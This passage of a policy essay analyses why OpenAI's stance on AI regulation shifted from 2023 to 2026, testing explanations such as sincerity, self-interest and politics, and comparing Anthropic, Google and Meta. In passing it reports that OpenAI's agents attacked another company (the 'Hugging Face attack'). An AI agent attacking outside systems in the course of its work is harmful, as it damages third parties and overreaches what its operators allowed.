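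If this is right, OpenAI should support strict rules even when they would put it at a disadvantage and have a real chance of passing. Some of its conduct in 2026 fits that prediction. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and in September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". A company that wanted only to look careful could have done so with smaller sacrifices, although OpenAI also had its reputation to repair after the Hugging Face attack.

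OpenAI's earlier record does not fit well with that of a company worried about AI. Such a company might well have opposed SB 1047 because it wanted one national law or feared that China would win, but it would then have kept asking Washington for a national law. In March 2025, when the administration invited proposals, OpenAI asked for a voluntary scheme instead. Sincere people may still have worked there throughout, and Pachocki's essay reads like the work of one, but their fears do not seem to have decided what the company asked for in 2025.

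### Self-interest

Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Princeton critics of 2023 suspected that licences would shut out competitors. If OpenAI wanted that, it would likely have asked for rules that cover small firms and open-weight models. It has mostly asked for the opposite. In 2025 it asked California to exempt start-ups, and in 2026 it asked Congress to exempt both start-ups and open models that are not at the frontier.

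Critics still suspect the labs of self-interest, but they now argue it more carefully. David Sacks wrote that the requirements in Amodei's latest plan, which is stricter than OpenAI's, are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The Next Web pointed out that well-funded labs already do everything on OpenAI's September list. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, takes a middle view in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the labs' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese. By his account, self-interest would be more likely to explain OpenAI's reported support for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hurt those Chinese rivals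 far more than an audit of American labs would.

Other critics think OpenAI calls for regulation to win goodwill and does not want the rules. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it once a real bill was proposed. OpenAI's actions up to 2025 fit this view very well. It asked for an American licensing system that no one had drafted, while it lobbied to soften a European law and opposed a Californian bill that was a week from passing.

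The pattern weakened in 2026, when OpenAI supported state laws that would soon apply to it. The September endorsements are weak evidence, because those four bills had already passed the legislature. OpenAI's support for outside assessment in the FRONTIER Act is better evidence, because Congress was still working on the bill and the assessors would examine OpenAI.

A self-interested company could still support audits that bind it. They would cost a lab of OpenAI's size very little, and if they came with preemption, they would replace a growing number of state duties. They might also head off harsher rules, such as the proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal penalties and a power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state. Lehane did not mention that proposal when he praised the states' work. An audit without enforcement power also cannot delay a launch, and a delay would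 cost far more than the audit. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for supporting a duty to notify the victims of a break-in, which would expose OpenAI to lawsuits and bad headlines over the kind of incident it had just had.

Brockman's political spending also supports the critics' view. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group opposed to rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. Charlie Blaettler, who works for a rival group, said that industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". OpenAI replied that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. They reportedly backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million, which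 suggests that Brockman's views or his sense of the politics had changed by September. But the first donation was still funding the group's work in October, while he was publicly calling for safeguards.

### A position that depends on the danger

OpenAI says it asks for stricter rules as its models become more dangerous. In 2023 Altman said the licence was not meant for the models that existed then. Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that the company's urgency was a response to "rapidly advancing capabilities". If this explanation is right, OpenAI should have asked for little while models were weak and for more as they improved, without ever asking for less.

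The events of 2026 fit this well. By then OpenAI had a model it classed as critical for hacking, and its agents had attacked another company. The events of 2025 are harder to reconcile with it, because OpenAI asked for less regulation than in 2023 even though models were clearly stronger. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached its High threshold for biological and chemical risk, the first product it had treated this way. A month later it asked California to accept a voluntary federal agreement in place of state requirements.

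OpenAI could answer that only severe danger counts and that even the models of 2025 fell short of it. Someone who held that view would have said in 2025 that a licence was premature, but would still have wanted the government to start building the agency. Altman instead agreed with Cruz that requiring prior approval at all would do great harm, and OpenAI asked for lasting protection from state laws on the most advanced models.

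Competition with China might explain OpenAI's position in 2025. DeepSeek's success early that year alarmed American companies, and Lehane's submission mentions China repeatedly. But Chinese models were still only about seven months behind American ones on average in 2026, when OpenAI asked for compulsory rules. If fear of China outweighed the danger in 2025 but not in 2026, the danger must have grown a great deal in a year, which is possible given what happened in July 2026. This explanation would also mean that OpenAI's support for rules could fade if China caught up, even if the models were more dangerous by then.

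### A changed company

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, said when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had lost out to products. Ilya Sutskever, who signed the 2023 superintelligence post with Altman and Brockman, left the same month. At least four of the six people thanked at the end of that post (Miles Brundage, Jade Leung, John Schulman and Helen Toner) had left the company or its board by the end of 2024. OpenAI dropped the idea of a licence at about that time, as we would expect if the idea had left with the people who designed it.

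Their departure does not explain the recovery, since Altman ran the company throughout and Lehane signed both the voluntary plan of March 2025 and the call for compulsory rules in September 2026. It also does not explain the lobbying in Brussels, which took place while most of them were still there. Shareholder pressure does little to explain the recovery either, because it should have made OpenAI less willing to accept regulation in 2026, when the company became more willing. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $50 million to Leading the Future. The firm has a stake in OpenAI, which is preparing to sell shares to the public.

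Politics explains more, since OpenAI emphasized what Washington wanted to hear, which was regulation for the senators in 2023 and beating China for the new administration in 2025. VandeHei and Allen describe its November campaign as an effort to align with a harsher Washington, and report that Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August, some of them "repackaged". Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also doubted the new proposals because OpenAI had opposed earlier safety rules.

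But politics cannot explain everything. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while Biden was president, and it published its blueprint five months before the midterms, when Trump had just rejected compulsory licensing. An explanation based on the political mood in Washington can also be made to fit almost any behaviour in hindsight, so the fit is weaker evidence that the explanation is right.

No single explanation covers the whole record. Most plausibly, the danger became real enough in 2026 for OpenAI to want binding rules again, politics affected how forcefully it said so, and self-interest shaped what it left out. The most important omission is a power to refuse a release, which could cost OpenAI far more than all the audits and reports combined.

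The new Congress may provide a better test of OpenAI's sincerity. Lau and colleagues note that Lori Trahan may go ahead with her revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author. If the bill keeps the power to suspend a model, OpenAI will have to take a position on legislation that could stop its releases and would leave stricter state laws in force. Supporting the whole bill would be strong evidence that OpenAI is sincere, while backing the audits and lobbying against the rest would support the critics' view.

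### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently than OpenAI. It asked for changes to SB 1047 in 2024 and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to a political group that opposes the preemption of state laws, which Amodei has called "too blunt". On 30 November 2026 Amodei again asked for the government to have the power to halt the development of dangerous models, writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits with no body to enforce them. Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

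Anthropic has moved in its own favour too. In February 2026 it gave up its pledge to pause, and the bill it circulated in October would override some state laws and allow a halt only in an emergency. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* points out that Amodei's latest appeal came two weeks after the largest stock market debut in history. Anthropic's shares were up more than 10 per cent on the day of the appeal, so investors do not seem to have minded it. They may have doubted that Congress would act, or thought that strict rules would suit Anthropic.

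Google's record is closer to OpenAI's. In 2025 it also asked the White House for a federal law overriding state rules on frontier models. By 2026 Hassabis was calling for an industry-led regulator, and in November he endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact on keeping AI under human control. Meta has resisted more openly. It refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed, and Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against Trump's executive order in May 2026.

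Three of the four companies therefore wanted more regulation in late 2026 than in 2025, so explanations specific to OpenAI, such as who left in 2024, are less important. More capable models and a changed political climate affected all of them. But Anthropic faced the same Chinese competitors and the same administration in 2025 and did not ask to be exempt from state laws, so OpenAI had a choice about how to respond.

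### Why motives matter less than the rule

A test that catches a dangerous model is equally useful whether the company asked for it out of fear, greed or worry about an election. The strength of the objections to a licence, such as delay and political abuse, doesn't depend on Altman's motives either. A legislator who took OpenAI's support as a guide would have favoured a licence in 2023, a voluntary scheme in 2025 and an advisory test in 2026. Over the same period, models became more capable and the reasons for outside testing became stronger.

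A lab's motives matter more when no law enforces its promises. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed would depend entirely on each lab's willingness to keep them, and OpenAI's changes of position since 2023 give good reason to doubt that it would keep them under pressure. Legislators also depend on the labs for facts that outsiders cannot easily check, such as how long a test takes or how much a delay would cost. The labs may be right about these, but they have a stake in the answers, so a committee should ask CAISI or UK AISI for independent figures.

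Considering a company's motives also helps in deciding which clauses to read most closely. OpenAI's blueprint includes a clause that lets a developer go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. The clause has a legitimate purpose, but it is also the one that a company eager to launch would want most.
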